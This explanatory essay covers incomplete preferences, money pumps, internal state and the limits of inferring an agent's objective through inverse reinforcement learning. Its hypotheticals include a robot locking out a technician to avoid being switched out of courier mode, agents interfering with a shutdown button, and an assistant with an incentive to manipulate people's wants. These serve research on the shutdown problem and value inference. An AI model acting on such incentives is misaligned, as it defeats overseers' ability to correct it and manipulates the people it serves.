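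Wentworth's main example of hidden state is a financial market. Suppose two investors in a market have $200 between them. Ann always keeps three quarters of her money in shares, and Ben keeps one quarter of his. If past price movements have left Ann with $150 and Ben with $50, together they want to hold $125 in shares. If Ann has $50 and Ben has $150, they want to hold only $75. Prices and total wealth may be the same in both cases, so an outsider who sees only those will find that the market's preferences depend on the path it has taken. No single utility function over the market's total holdings accounts for both cases.

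The market is nevertheless hard to exploit. Suppose Ann and Ben have already made every exchange that benefits them both, and each accepts only trades that leave them no worse off. If an outsider led them through a series of trades that returned the market to its original holdings minus a fee, one of them would have to end up worse off. Otherwise, they could have divided the original holdings better, and would already have done so. Wentworth concludes that the market acts like a committee of investors, and that their shares of the wealth are its hidden state.

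His argument covers only choices without uncertainty, and he calls extending it to uncertainty an open problem. For incomplete preferences in general, there is an established result that covers uncertainty. In *The shape of incomplete preferences*, Nau drops completeness from a standard set of axioms for choice under uncertainty and finds that representing the preferences takes a set of expected-utility functions, where complete preferences would need only one. Nau calls these functions "state-dependent", but the states are conditions of the world, such as whether it rains, not states of the agent's memory.

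### A rule that remembers

The committee avoids one kind of loss but incurs another. Suppose it has a pepperoni pizza, and someone will offer to swap it for a mushroom pizza and then swap the mushroom for a pepperoni plus $1. The committee vetoes the first trade, so it keeps the pepperoni but misses the dollar. Thornley makes this criticism and proposes a different rule.

His account starts from the difference between indifference and a *preferential gap*. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose the first if a dollar is added to it. But a person who cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar. An agent has a preferential gap if it still lacks a preference after a small improvement to either option. A single choice between the egg and the album cannot reveal the gap, because the agent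 has to pick one. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises a similar problem with the human comparisons that developers use to train AI systems. Those comparisons usually don't let people say that two answers are incomparable, and forcing a choice can make a fully rational person look irrational.

An agent with a gap faces a money pump. It might trade the egg for the album, since it does not prefer the egg, and then trade the album for the egg minus $1, since it does not prefer the album to that either. It would then have something strictly worse than what it started with. But its preferences permit these trades without requiring them. Under Thornley's rule, the agent never chooses an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down, so after giving up the egg, it refuses the egg minus $1 and keeps the album.

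Thornley argues that this rule never requires the agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which offers are coming, and it reasons backwards from them. Suppose the agent gives up A to reach a choice between B and C, and the rule forbids B because B is worse than A. The agent can still take C, which would go against its preferences only if C were worse than B. In that case C would also be worse than A, and an agent that looked ahead would have kept A.

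Gustafsson rejects this solution for rational agents because he assumes that what it is rational to choose depends only on the options still ahead. Thornley replies that a forecast about AI requires a different assumption, that advanced systems will in fact ignore the options they turned down. He argues that they have a good reason to take those options into account.

This defence depends on the agent's internal state. Suppose two agents with the same preferences each hold the album and can trade it for the egg minus $1. The first gave up the egg to get the album, while the second had the album all along. The rule forbids the first agent from making the trade but allows the second to make it. An observer who records only the current options will see the agents behave differently in the same situation. If someone erases the first agent's memory, it may accept the trade and lose the dollar.

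One commenter describes Thornley's agent as having incomplete preferences "plus a memory", and argues that it will come to look like an agent with complete preferences, because as it turns down more options, its past choices settle more of the comparisons its preferences left open. If so, the utility function that eventually fits its behaviour will depend partly on the order in which the options arrived.

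### Would the agent gain by filling in its preferences?

Wentworth later changed his mind about committees. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and Lorell argue that the members can do better by bargaining in advance, and that the bargain fills in the missing preferences.

Suppose the pizza committee will receive one of two offers tomorrow, with equal probability. The first would raise the pepperoni member's utility by 3 and lower the mushroom member's by 1, and the second would do the reverse. If each member keeps its veto, the committee will refuse either offer. Its four possible plans have these expected results:

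| Plan | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept only the first | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Accept either | 1 | 1 |

Each member expects to gain 1 if they agree today to accept whichever offer comes. The committee will then act as if it maximised the sum of its members' utilities, which is a single utility function. More generally, if the committee can choose between plans at random and no other plan is better for every member than the one it chooses, the chosen plan maximises some weighted sum of their utilities.

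The argument holds only if the members can bind themselves to a deal, because once an offer arrives one of them will want to back out. They must also have something to trade. If the committee knows that only the first offer will come, and the pepperoni member has no way to compensate the mushroom member, no bargain helps both.

Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies that the missed gains come from how the committee chooses. In Petersen's view, Wentworth and Lorell assume an agent that looks only one step ahead and departs from a default only for something it strictly prefers. An agent can instead compare whole plans, discard every dominated plan (one that is strictly worse than another), and follow any of the rest. As it acts, it avoids plans it previously had reason to discard. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule will not end up with a dominated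 plan, and extends the result to uncertainty for agents that plan in suitable ways. In the extra-dollar case, the agent discards plain pepperoni and ends up with either mushroom or pepperoni plus $1. In the table above, it discards "refuse both offers" and may follow any of the other three plans.

In the comments, Wentworth objects that this only moves the problem to the beginning, when the agent picks a plan. From then on, the agent acts as though it had complete preferences that favour that plan. For example, an agent that accepts only the first offer looks as if it gives the pepperoni member more than three times the weight of the mushroom member.

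Petersen responds that a utility function fitted to one choice may predict the next choice wrongly. When the options are pepperoni, pepperoni plus $1, and mushroom, the agent might take either of the last two. One could describe it as indifferent between them. But an indifferent agent choosing next between pepperoni plus $1, mushroom, and mushroom plus $1 would have to take the mushroom plus $1, while the agent with a gap might still take the pepperoni plus $1.

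Petersen accepts that gaps in an agent's preferences can shrink when options come as a surprise. An agent that gave up pepperoni for mushroom and is then unexpectedly offered pepperoni minus $1 must refuse, although its original preferences did not rank mushroom against pepperoni minus $1. But it can still choose either the best pepperoni option or the best mushroom option. If options fall into several groups, and the agent can compare any two options within a group but none across groups, it always has at least one option in each group that it is free to choose. These proofs do not cover cases that combine unforeseen options with chance events.

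Petersen is right that avoiding dominated strategies does not require complete preferences. Wentworth and Lorell are also right that an agent that plans ahead will often end up acting as though it had settled on fixed weights. But the bargain does not determine which weights. In the table, any weight on the pepperoni member between one third and three times the other member's makes "accept either" the best plan, and under Petersen's rule the agent need not choose that plan. Two copies of one agent could adopt different plans from the same starting point. An observer would then fit a different utility function to each copy because of its stored plan, which is part of its internal state.

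### Ranking outcomes together with internal states

Wentworth handles preferences that depend on the past by including the hidden state in the outcomes being ranked, just as adding the battery level reconciled the delivery robot's choices earlier. Suppose a traveller prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. The conflict disappears if each city is split into separate outcomes according to where the traveller came from. One can repeat this until the outcomes include everything the preferences depend on. The added detail might be a delivery robot's mode or a language model's current persona.

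This keeps the preferences fixed, but they may still be incomplete. The traveller cannot go directly from one version of New York to the other, so their choices can't show which one they prefer. A market cannot choose between two distributions of wealth either, because its investors won't give their money away. Wentworth therefore describes the preferences over these fuller states as those of a committee.

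The repair also makes prediction harder. An observer who does not know the agent's internal state can no longer predict what it will choose. With enough hidden states, one can explain almost any pattern of choices, just as one can by redescribing outcomes freely. Thornley points out that the coherence argument yields no predictions about an agent until someone specifies what its preferences are about.

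A further difficulty appears when the agent can affect its own state. Suppose a robot has a courier mode, in which it prefers delivering a parcel to cleaning a floor, and a cleaning mode, in which it prefers the reverse. Let u(o, s) be a utility function that fits its choices between outcomes o within each mode s. Then the function

U(o, s) = u(o, s) + c(s)

fits them equally well for any numbers c(s), because a constant added to every outcome in a mode cancels out of choices within that mode. As long as the robot cannot influence its mode, these constants make no difference to what it does.

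The constants added to each mode's utilities matter as soon as the robot can influence which mode it is in. Suppose success at the current mode's preferred task has a utility of 1 and failure has 0. A technician is coming to switch the robot from courier to cleaning mode, where it is certain to succeed. If both constants are 0, the robot gains nothing by preventing the switch. If courier mode's constant is 0.2 instead, staying in that mode is worth p + 0.2, where p is the robot's chance of delivering the parcel. The robot should then lock the technician out even if this cuts its chance of success to 81%, since 0.81 + 0.2 is more than 1. If the constant is −0.2, the robot has an incentive to seek out the technician. It has no incentive either way only when staying and switching have exactly equal expected utility, and its choices within the two modes cannot show whether they do.

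A robot can have a reason to prevent the switch even if its utility function leaves out internal states. If it judges every future by its current courier preferences, it will expect fewer deliveries after the switch.

A preferential gap may avoid this problem, because slightly improving either option does not create a preference. Thornley has proposed using such gaps to build agents that do not resist shutdown, an extreme change of state. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes how Cullen and colleagues train agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button can delay the end of the game. The reward is designed to make them choose randomly between shorter and longer games and collect as many coins as they can in either. An agent that chose every possible length with equal probability would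 show no tendency to prolong its own operation.

Wentworth doubts that such gaps would last in a capable agent. He pictures the agent as a committee in which one member wants the shutdown button pressed and another wants it left alone. Like the pizza committee, the two might agree to a bargain, with the button pressed in some circumstances and protected in others. The agent would then have a reason to interfere with the button. Petersen replies that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions on choice under uncertainty that are meant to prevent this. However, Petersen has not yet worked out how an agent would behave under both those conditions and Petersen's own rule.

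## How much does behaviour reveal about an objective when the decision rule is known?

Even if an observer knows exactly how an agent turns its objective into actions, the agent's behaviour in a single environment usually narrows the objective only to a set of candidates. These candidates all lead to the same behaviour in that environment but can lead to very different behaviour once it changes. Watching the agent in several environments can remove most of the ambiguity, as long as its objective stays the same.

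Inferring a reward function from behaviour is called *inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL), because reinforcement learning goes the other way, from a reward function to a policy. IRL needs a *decision rule*, an assumption about how an agent's objective leads to its behaviour. A delivery robot's choice of corridor A is evidence that its objective favours corridor A only if the robot tends to do what its objective favours. Nobody knows a real agent's decision rule exactly, a problem the next section discusses, but assuming that the observer knows it shows the most that behaviour could reveal.

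The computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who formally introduced IRL in 2000, recognised that if an agent gets the same reward whatever it does, every policy is optimal, including the observed one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that further observations can't rule out this candidate, because an agent with a constant reward might do anything. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, mention another degenerate candidate, which rewards only the actions the agent takes, like the utility function of the twitching robot.

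### Two decision rules

IRL usually models the agent's situation as a *Markov decision process*, which has five parts besides a starting point:

- a set of states s
- a set of actions a
- a transition function τ, which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′
- a reward function R(s, a, s′)
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1

The next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent's policy depends only on the current state. If the agent's memory affects its choices, the modeller has to include that memory in the state.

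Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q\*(s, a) = the expected value of R(s, a, s′) + γ × (the largest Q\*(s′, a′) over actions a′).

An *optimal* agent always takes an action with the highest Q\*. A *Boltzmann* agent makes mistakes, but makes larger ones less often. It takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ\*(s, a)), where β measures how reliable it is. If it has two actions, with Q\* values of 0.5 and 0.4, it takes the better one 73% of the time when β = 10 and almost always when β = 100.

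Cao and colleagues use a similar rule, in which the agent maximises its return plus a bonus for keeping its choices random. For decisions with no later consequences, the two noisy rules give the same choice probabilities.

### What choices leave open

Noisy choices reveal more about an agent's objective than optimal choices do. Under the Boltzmann rule, the logarithm of the odds between two actions equals β times the difference in their Q\* values. An observer who knows that β = 10 and sees a 73:27 split can infer that the better action's Q\* value is higher by about 0.1. An optimal agent would take the better action every time, which would show only that this action is at least as good as the other. The uneven split also rules out a constant reward, because a noisy agent with a constant reward would take all actions equally often.

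Suppose an agent has four possible actions in each of ten states, and the reward depends only on the state and action. The reward function then consists of 40 numbers. The policy has four probabilities in each state, which must add up to 1, so it supplies only 30 independent numbers. Knowing the policy therefore leaves the reward function with ten degrees of freedom, one for each state.

Cao and colleagues show that the missing numbers are the values of the states, meaning the total that the agent can expect from each state onwards. An observer can pick any values v(s), and exactly one reward function will produce both those values and the observed policy:

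R(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the expected value of v(s′)),

where λ is the weight on the randomness bonus. If v is zero everywhere, the reward for an action is just λ times the logarithm of its probability. This reward function restates the policy, much as the table for the three-state machine restated its program. Since some reward function fits every policy that gives each action a chance, IRL in one environment can't test whether the agent has an objective. It assumes that there is one and asks what it might be.

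*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) fully describes the ambiguity for rewards that can also depend on the next state. Behaviour under either noisy rule determines the reward function up to two kinds of change, *potential shaping* and redistribution of reward over next states.

Potential shaping replaces R with

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

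where Φ assigns any number to each state. Suppose a robot walks from the parcel room through a corridor to an office, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 100 for the corridor and 0 elsewhere. Shaping adds 90 to the reward for entering the corridor and subtracts 100 from the reward for leaving it. The subtraction comes one step later, so it counts as 90 and cancels the gain. Along any path, the added terms cancel in this way until only −Φ of the starting state is left, which is the same for every policy. The robot's behaviour therefore can't show whether it gets a large reward for entering the corridor and an equally large penalty for leaving, or neither.

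Redistribution changes the rewards for the possible results of an action while keeping their probability-weighted average the same. For example, if an action is equally likely to lead to either of two states, redistribution can add 5 to the reward for reaching one and subtract 5 from the reward for reaching the other. It can also change the rewards for transitions that never happen by any amount.

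If the agent always chooses optimally, the observer learns less than this. The agent's behaviour shows which actions are best, but not how the others rank or how much worse they are. In the first section, the delivery robot gave on-time delivery a utility of 1, late delivery 0.6 and a missing parcel 0. If the robot could always deliver on time, an optimal robot would behave the same way with the last two numbers swapped. Skalse and Abate prove that optimal behaviour always leaves some ambiguity of this kind, except where there is only one state with two actions. They assume that the observer sees every optimal action. Without that assumption, if the agent settles on one of two equally good actions, the observer can't tell that the other is just as good.

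### Why the ambiguity is harmless at first

Two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. The behaviour of an agent that chooses noisily leaves only the first two undetermined, so every reward function consistent with that behaviour ranks policies identically in the environment where the observer saw the agent. Suppose a developer infers one of these reward functions from a noisy robot and uses it to train a new robot in the same building with the same discount factor. The developer doesn't need to know which one is the true reward, because any change that raises the new robot's expected return under the inferred reward also raises it under the true one.

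If an agent is known to choose optimally, the reward functions consistent with its behaviour share the same optimal policies but may rank other policies differently. These differences are harmless if a new robot trained on the inferred reward function learns to act optimally. But if the developer infers that losing a parcel is better than delivering it late, when the reverse is true, a half-trained robot that can't yet deliver on time would learn to lose parcels.

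These guarantees assume unlimited data and the correct decision rule. They also hold only for the original transition function and discount factor.

### When the environment changes

Suppose a robot can put a parcel into a chute (action a) or leave it at the front desk (action b). The chute leads to office s1 or office s2 with equal probability. Reward function R1 assigns 1 if the parcel reaches s1 and 0 if it reaches s2, while R2 assigns 1 for s2 and 0 for s1. Both assign 0.4 to leaving the parcel at the desk, and nothing that happens afterwards affects the reward. A technician then adjusts the chute so that parcels reach s1 90% of the time.

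| | R1 | R2 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of b | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Value of a, original chute | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of choosing a if β = 10 | 73% | 73% |
| Value of a, adjusted chute | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Chance of choosing a if β = 10 | 99% | 5% |

R1 and R2 differ only by redistribution, so no amount of data from the original chute can distinguish them. With the adjusted chute, a robot with R1 would nearly always use the chute, while a robot with R2 would nearly always go to the desk. An observer who mistook R1 for R2, or the reverse, would predict the opposite of what the robot does.

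Skalse and Abate describe a similar reversal on a slippery grid, where a robot that tries to move right is equally likely to go right, up-right or down-right. One reward function could assign 1 to each of these moves. Another could assign −1 to going straight right and 2 to each diagonal, which also averages 1. If leftward moves have the opposite values, both functions favour aiming right. On a dry floor, where the robot always goes where it aims, the second function favours going left.

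They prove that this problem arises for any decision rule under which redistribution makes no difference to behaviour, including optimal choice and both noisy rules. Under any of these rules, if the transition function changes in even one state, behaviour in the old environment can't guarantee that an inferred reward function has the right optimal policies in the new one.

They also measure how wrong it could be, on a scale where 0 means two reward functions rank all policies identically and 1 means they rank them in opposite orders. After any change to the transition function, every set of candidates that behaviour could not separate contains pairs whose distance is 1 or arbitrarily close to 1. R1 and R2 are such a pair once the technician has adjusted the chute. The true reward function can't be close to both members of a pair, so at least one candidate must be at a distance of about 0.5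 or more from it.

The same two results hold for a change of discount factor, because of potential shaping, as long as the agent's actions make some difference to what happens next. In the corridor example, the extra 90 for entering and the penalty of 100 for leaving cancel when γ is 0.9. If γ is 0.95, the penalty counts as 95 and the corridor route loses 5. A larger Φ can make this loss arbitrarily large, so shaping can reverse any preference between this route and one that avoids the corridor. A developer who learns a reward function from a short-sighted agent and gives it to a more patient one has no guarantee that the new agent will have the same preferences.

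### How bad is the worst case?

These are worst-case results. Whatever the true reward function is, some candidates that fit the behaviour equally well will fail badly after the change. The theorems don't show that those candidates are plausible or that a learning algorithm would choose one.

Suppose the technician raises the chance of reaching s1 only from 50% to 51%. A candidate can reverse the robot's choice only if it has huge rewards that almost cancel, such as −49.5 at s1 and 50.5 at s2, which average 0.5 with the original chute and −0.5 with the adjusted one. If all rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the adjustment changes the value of using the chute by at most 0.01, and the robot will still prefer it to the desk. But R1 and R2 also satisfy that limit, and they disagree completely when the chance rises from 50% to 90%. Limits on the size of rewards therefore help most when the new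 environment is close to the old one.

Skalse and Abate show that no rule for choosing among candidate reward functions can by itself guarantee that the chosen one is correct. When several candidates fit the same behaviour, the rule picks one, but another might be the true one. Choosing the simplest candidate helps only if the agents in question tend to have simple reward functions. If they do, and if their behaviour distinguishes the simple candidates from one another, the inferred reward function will probably be right.

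Skalse and Abate also note that their theorems about changed transitions don't apply if the reward can depend only on the current state and action, because there is then no reward to redistribute between possible next states. Even with this restriction, an observer of the original chute may be unable to tell R1 from R2. Suppose that every reward arrives one step later, when the parcel is already in an office or at the desk. Each reward then depends only on the current state, but the observer still can't tell which one the system has. The remaining ambiguity is the choice of one number per state, which Cao and colleagues identified.

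The difficulty also affects objectives other than reward functions. *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) assumes that the observer knows the rewards but not the agent's attitude to risk. The agent maximises the expected utility of its total reward. Suppose it takes €50 for certain over an even chance of €150 or nothing. If nothing has utility 0 and €150 has utility 1, then €50 has a utility of at least 0.5, but it could be 0.55 or 0.9. If the chance of winning €150 rises to 70%, the agent will gamble if its utility for €50 is 0.55, but not if it is 0.9. Lazzati and Metelli prove that a utility function can fit the observed behaviour and still give wrong predictions when either the transitions or the rewards change.

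Their model also shows how an agent with a fixed objective can appear to change its preferences. They expect most people who already have €1,000 to choose a gamble on €150 over a certain €50, and most people who have earned nothing to choose the certain €50. A single utility function for total earnings can produce both choices. An observer who leaves total earnings out of the state will see the agent choose differently in what looks like the same situation.

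### Observing the agent in several environments

The adjusted chute causes trouble for an observer who has to predict what the robot will do, but it gives useful evidence to one who can watch. Let x and y be the rewards at s1 and s2, and suppose the observer knows that β is 10 and that the desk pays 0.4. With the original chute, the robot uses it 73% of the time, so the chute must be worth 0.1 more than the desk:

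0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5.

If the robot then uses the adjusted chute 99.3% of the time, that chute must be worth 0.5 more than the desk:

0.9x + 0.1y = 0.9.

The only solution is x = 1 and y = 0, which is R1.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version for noisy agents. If an agent has the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, its two policies together determine the reward for each state and action up to an added constant. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition for "sufficiently different" that a computer can check.

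Each environment has its own unknown state values, so ten states and two environments give 20 unknowns. The rewards calculated from the first environment must equal those calculated from the second, which gives one linear equation for every state and action. If these equations leave only one degree of freedom, behaviour determines the rewards up to a constant added to all of them. This happens when the matrix of the equations has rank 2n − 1, where n is the number of states. The rank depends only on the transitions and discount factors, so an experimenter can check a planned pair of environments before observing anything.

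Testing in two environments can also refute the assumption that a noisy agent has an objective of this kind, whereas any single policy is consistent with it. In the example with ten states and four actions, two policies supply 60 independent numbers but the reward function has only 40, so most pairs of policies fit no common reward function.

Optimal agents reveal less per test, so the choice of environments matters more. Amin and Singh separate two sources of ambiguity. *Representational* ambiguity covers the constant reward and the choice of unit and zero point. No test removes it, but they regard it as superficial because, as with utilities, the unit and zero point don't affect behaviour. *Experimental* ambiguity comes from not having tried enough environments.

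An agent in a maze that always takes the shortest route to square x illustrates experimental ambiguity. There could be a reward only at x, or also a smaller one at y, a square on the way. When the walls are moved, the agent's routes show that y is rewarding too. In another maze, the agent goes to y instead of x if x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most four. If the discount factor is 0.8, the reward at y must then be at least 0.8⁷, or about 21%, of the reward at x.

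Amin and Singh first consider an experimenter who can make any action lead anywhere. They assume that rewards depend only on the state and that the experimenter sees what the agent would do in every state. The experimenter begins by pairing up the states and letting the agent either stay where it is or move to the other state in its pair. Each round halves the number of states that could be the best, and a similar series of rounds finds the worst. The experimenter then compares each remaining state with gambles between the best and worst states, the method used in the first section to give late delivery a utility of 0.6. Each of these experiments halves the range of possible rewards.

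The procedure needs few experiments because each one tests all the states at once. For 1,000 states and an accuracy of 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, it takes about 27 experiments: ten to find the best state, ten to find the worst and seven to adjust the odds. The number of experiments grows with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error.

Real experimenters have less control, so Amin and Singh also simulated an agent on a ten-by-ten grid where the experimenter could only add or remove walls. One square had a reward of 10, five had a reward of 1 and the rest had none. A standard method that uses a single maze typically misjudged some square's reward by more than 5, even with the best of the many combinations of maze and settings they tried. Their own method picks each new maze to guarantee ruling out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible.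 They prove that it rules out almost as many as the best possible strategy while using only slightly more mazes.

Some ambiguity remains however many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove that behaviour can never determine the full reward function if part of the state, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. A robot might get an extra reward of 5 whenever it rains, but every policy collects the same extra amount because the robot can't affect the rain. This does no harm when the new environment is another building with its own weather, and Rolland and colleagues give conditions under which an incomplete reward function is still good enough for a new environment. The extra reward would matter a great deal if the robot could learn to make it rain, because different policies could then collect different amounts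 of it.

The observer can also assume that the agent's reward function has a restricted form. If it is a weighted sum of a few known features, such as the number of parcels delivered and the distance travelled, the observer needs to find only the weights. Rolland and colleagues show that the weights are easier to find when there are fewer features. But the observer will draw the wrong conclusion if the agent's reward also depends on a feature left out of the sum.

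### The same agent in every test

All these methods assume that the agent has one reward function and follows the same decision rule in every test. Suppose the delivery robot has two internal modes, with R1 in one and R2 in the other, and is in R1 mode when it uses the original chute. If adjusting the chute switches its mode, the observer will find that the original chute is worth 0.5 and the adjusted one 0.1. The equations then give x = 0 and y = 1. R2 fits both observations exactly, although the robot was using R1 in the first test.

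A third test might expose the mistake. If the technician sets the chance of reaching s1 to 10%, R2 implies the chute is worth 0.9, but a robot that has gone back to R1 mode will behave as if it were worth 0.1. No single pair of rewards fits all three results, so the observer can conclude that something other than the chute has changed. The data alone don't show whether the change was in the robot's objective, its decision rule or its beliefs about the chute. A language model that adopts different personas in different tests would pose the same problem.

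The previous section's repair, including the mode in the state, lets one reward function cover both modes, but the observer must then test the robot in each mode separately. Even then, if a timer changes the mode and nothing the robot does can affect it, Rolland and colleagues' result shows that testing in any number of environments cannot reveal how much the robot values being in one mode compared with the other. These values are the constants c(s) from the previous section.

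## What if the agent's rationality and beliefs are also unknown?

If an observer does not know how rational an agent is, the agent's behaviour is compatible with every possible reward function, and watching it in more environments does not rule any out. If the observer does not know the agent's beliefs either, a strong desire and a confident belief can lead to the same choices. The observer can narrow down the reward function only by adding assumptions that do not come from the agent's behaviour.

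### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result of a reward function R and a *planner* p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and errors. It corresponds to the decision rule in the previous section, except that the observer now has to infer it. A pair (p, R) is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π.

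Suppose an agent always picks A over B. At least three pairs are compatible with this:

| Reward for A | Reward for B | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Maximise the reward |
| 0 | 1 | Minimise the reward |
| 0 | 0 | Pick A out of habit, whatever the reward |

All three predict the same choice, but they would lead a developer to build very different assistants for the agent. An assistant that maximised the first reward function would fetch A, one that maximised the second would fetch B, and one that maximised the third would have no reason to fetch either.

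Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore its input and always return the same policy. They call this a "no free lunch" result, a name for theorems showing that no method of inference works without assumptions.

An assistant cannot avoid the problem by acting cautiously. Its *regret* is how far its return falls short of the best achievable return. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever the assistant does, some reward function gives it at least half the largest possible regret. If A and B can each be worth anything from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 2. An assistant that chooses between them by tossing a coin can still have a regret of 1, and no policy has a better worst case.

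In the previous section, the observer could work out a robot's rewards from two settings of a parcel chute, but only because the observer knew that β, which measures the robot's reliability, was 10. A robot with a β of −10, which tends to choose the worse action, would produce the same data if its rewards were −1 for office s1, 0 for s2 and −0.4 for the desk. Only the product of β and the rewards affects the robot's choices, and reversing both signs leaves that product unchanged in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, so further observation cannot rule out any of the combinations of rationality and rewards that fit its behavior.

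### Does simplicity single out the true pair?

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists often prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair (a reward function and a planner that turns it into behavior) by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. They argue that some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the agent's behavior can be, and that the true pair is probably more complex.

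A program that produces a compatible pair needs only a short addition, which applies the planner to the reward function, to produce the policy. No compatible pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. But anyone who has a program for the policy can turn it into any of these pairs by adding a few symbols:

- a planner that always follows π, with a reward of 0 for everything
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for doing what π would do and 0 for anything else
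- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for doing what π would do and 0 for anything else

It is also hard to use simplicity to distinguish the true pair, planner p and reward function R, from its opposite. The planner −p reverses the sign of a reward function and then applies p, so giving −R to −p produces the same policy as giving R to p. The two minus signs barely lengthen the program, so a search for short programs could return −R, which reverses all of a person's actual preferences.

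The argument that the true pair is more complex is that it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied the Allais problem, participants differed over which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one answer.

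Armstrong and Mindermann offer this claim only as a conjecture, and it is the weakest step in their argument. A complicated pair can still be the shortest way to produce complicated behaviour. For the delivery robot that stores three utilities and maximises their expected value, the shortest program for its policy may well be the one it runs. The absurd pairs would then have to contain that program plus a few more symbols, so the true pair would be slightly shorter. It is much less clear that a human brain has separate parts corresponding to a planner and a reward function.

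A narrow win also depends on the programming language. Suppose a language has a built-in command for maximising but needs ten extra bits to express minimising. A standard simplicity rule halves a hypothesis's initial probability for each extra bit, so the maximiser would start out 1,024 times as probable as the minimiser. A language with a built-in command for minimising, which needed ten extra bits to express maximising, would reverse those odds. The agent's behaviour is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the language. Choosing the first language means assuming in advance that agents usually pursue what they want.

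Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their result depends on the language. It is false in an artificial language that encodes the true pair as "0" and gives every other pair an extremely long encoding. They therefore restrict it to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number can be written in little space. Standard programming languages meet this condition, so the restriction is mild.

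Other measures of simplicity do no better. The habit pair still does well if running time counts as well as length, because following π takes no longer than running π. Limiting the complexity of the reward function alone favours the reward that is always zero, and limiting that of the planner alone favours the two planners that depend only on immediate reward. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd pairs but allow others, such as one that uses the habit in some states and a reward for obeying π in the rest.

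### Normative assumptions

People often agree when they judge each other's desires and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that nobody could derive from observation alone. These *normative assumptions* concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. For example, most people assume that someone who loses a game of chess was trying to win. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this limit of observation to the philosopher David Hume's argument that we can't derive what ought to be from facts about what is.

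Every practical method of inferring rewards makes some such assumption. The Boltzmann rule assumes that agents make large mistakes less often than small ones, so it leads to wrong conclusions when someone repeats a serious mistake. Other methods infer a person's preferences together with particular biases, such as short-sighted planning, and so assume that their list of biases is complete enough.

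*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes learning the link between rewards and behaviour from cases where the rewards are known. These cases reveal how an agent plans. For example, the agent that picks A out of habit would keep picking A even if its reward function favoured B. But applying this knowledge to an agent with unknown rewards requires assuming that it plans in the same way.

Normative assumptions also determine whether a change in an agent's internal state counts as a change in what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann consider people whose behaviour someone else has altered through manipulative advertising or, in extreme cases, drugs or brain surgery. Someone who buys a product after seeing a manipulative advertisement may be fully rational, with a reward function that favours the product once they have seen the advertisement. Or they may want the same things as before, and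 the advertisement may have interfered with their planning. Both explanations fit everything the person does before and after seeing it. The same two explanations could also explain why a delivery robot behaves differently in another mode.

The choice between them affects what an AI assistant would do. Armstrong and Mindermann show that an assistant that assigns even a small probability to the first explanation may have a reason to manipulate people into wanting things that are very easy to provide.

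### Beliefs that bets do not reveal

Even an observer who knows that an agent is rational may be unable to infer its reward function without knowing its beliefs. In another of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker and has a hand that loses only if her opponent, Bob, holds one unlikely pair of cards. Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that she will probably lose. The two reward functions are exact opposites, yet she is maximising her reward in either case. Her choices when she knows Bob's cards would show which explanation is right, if the observer can still assume she is rational.

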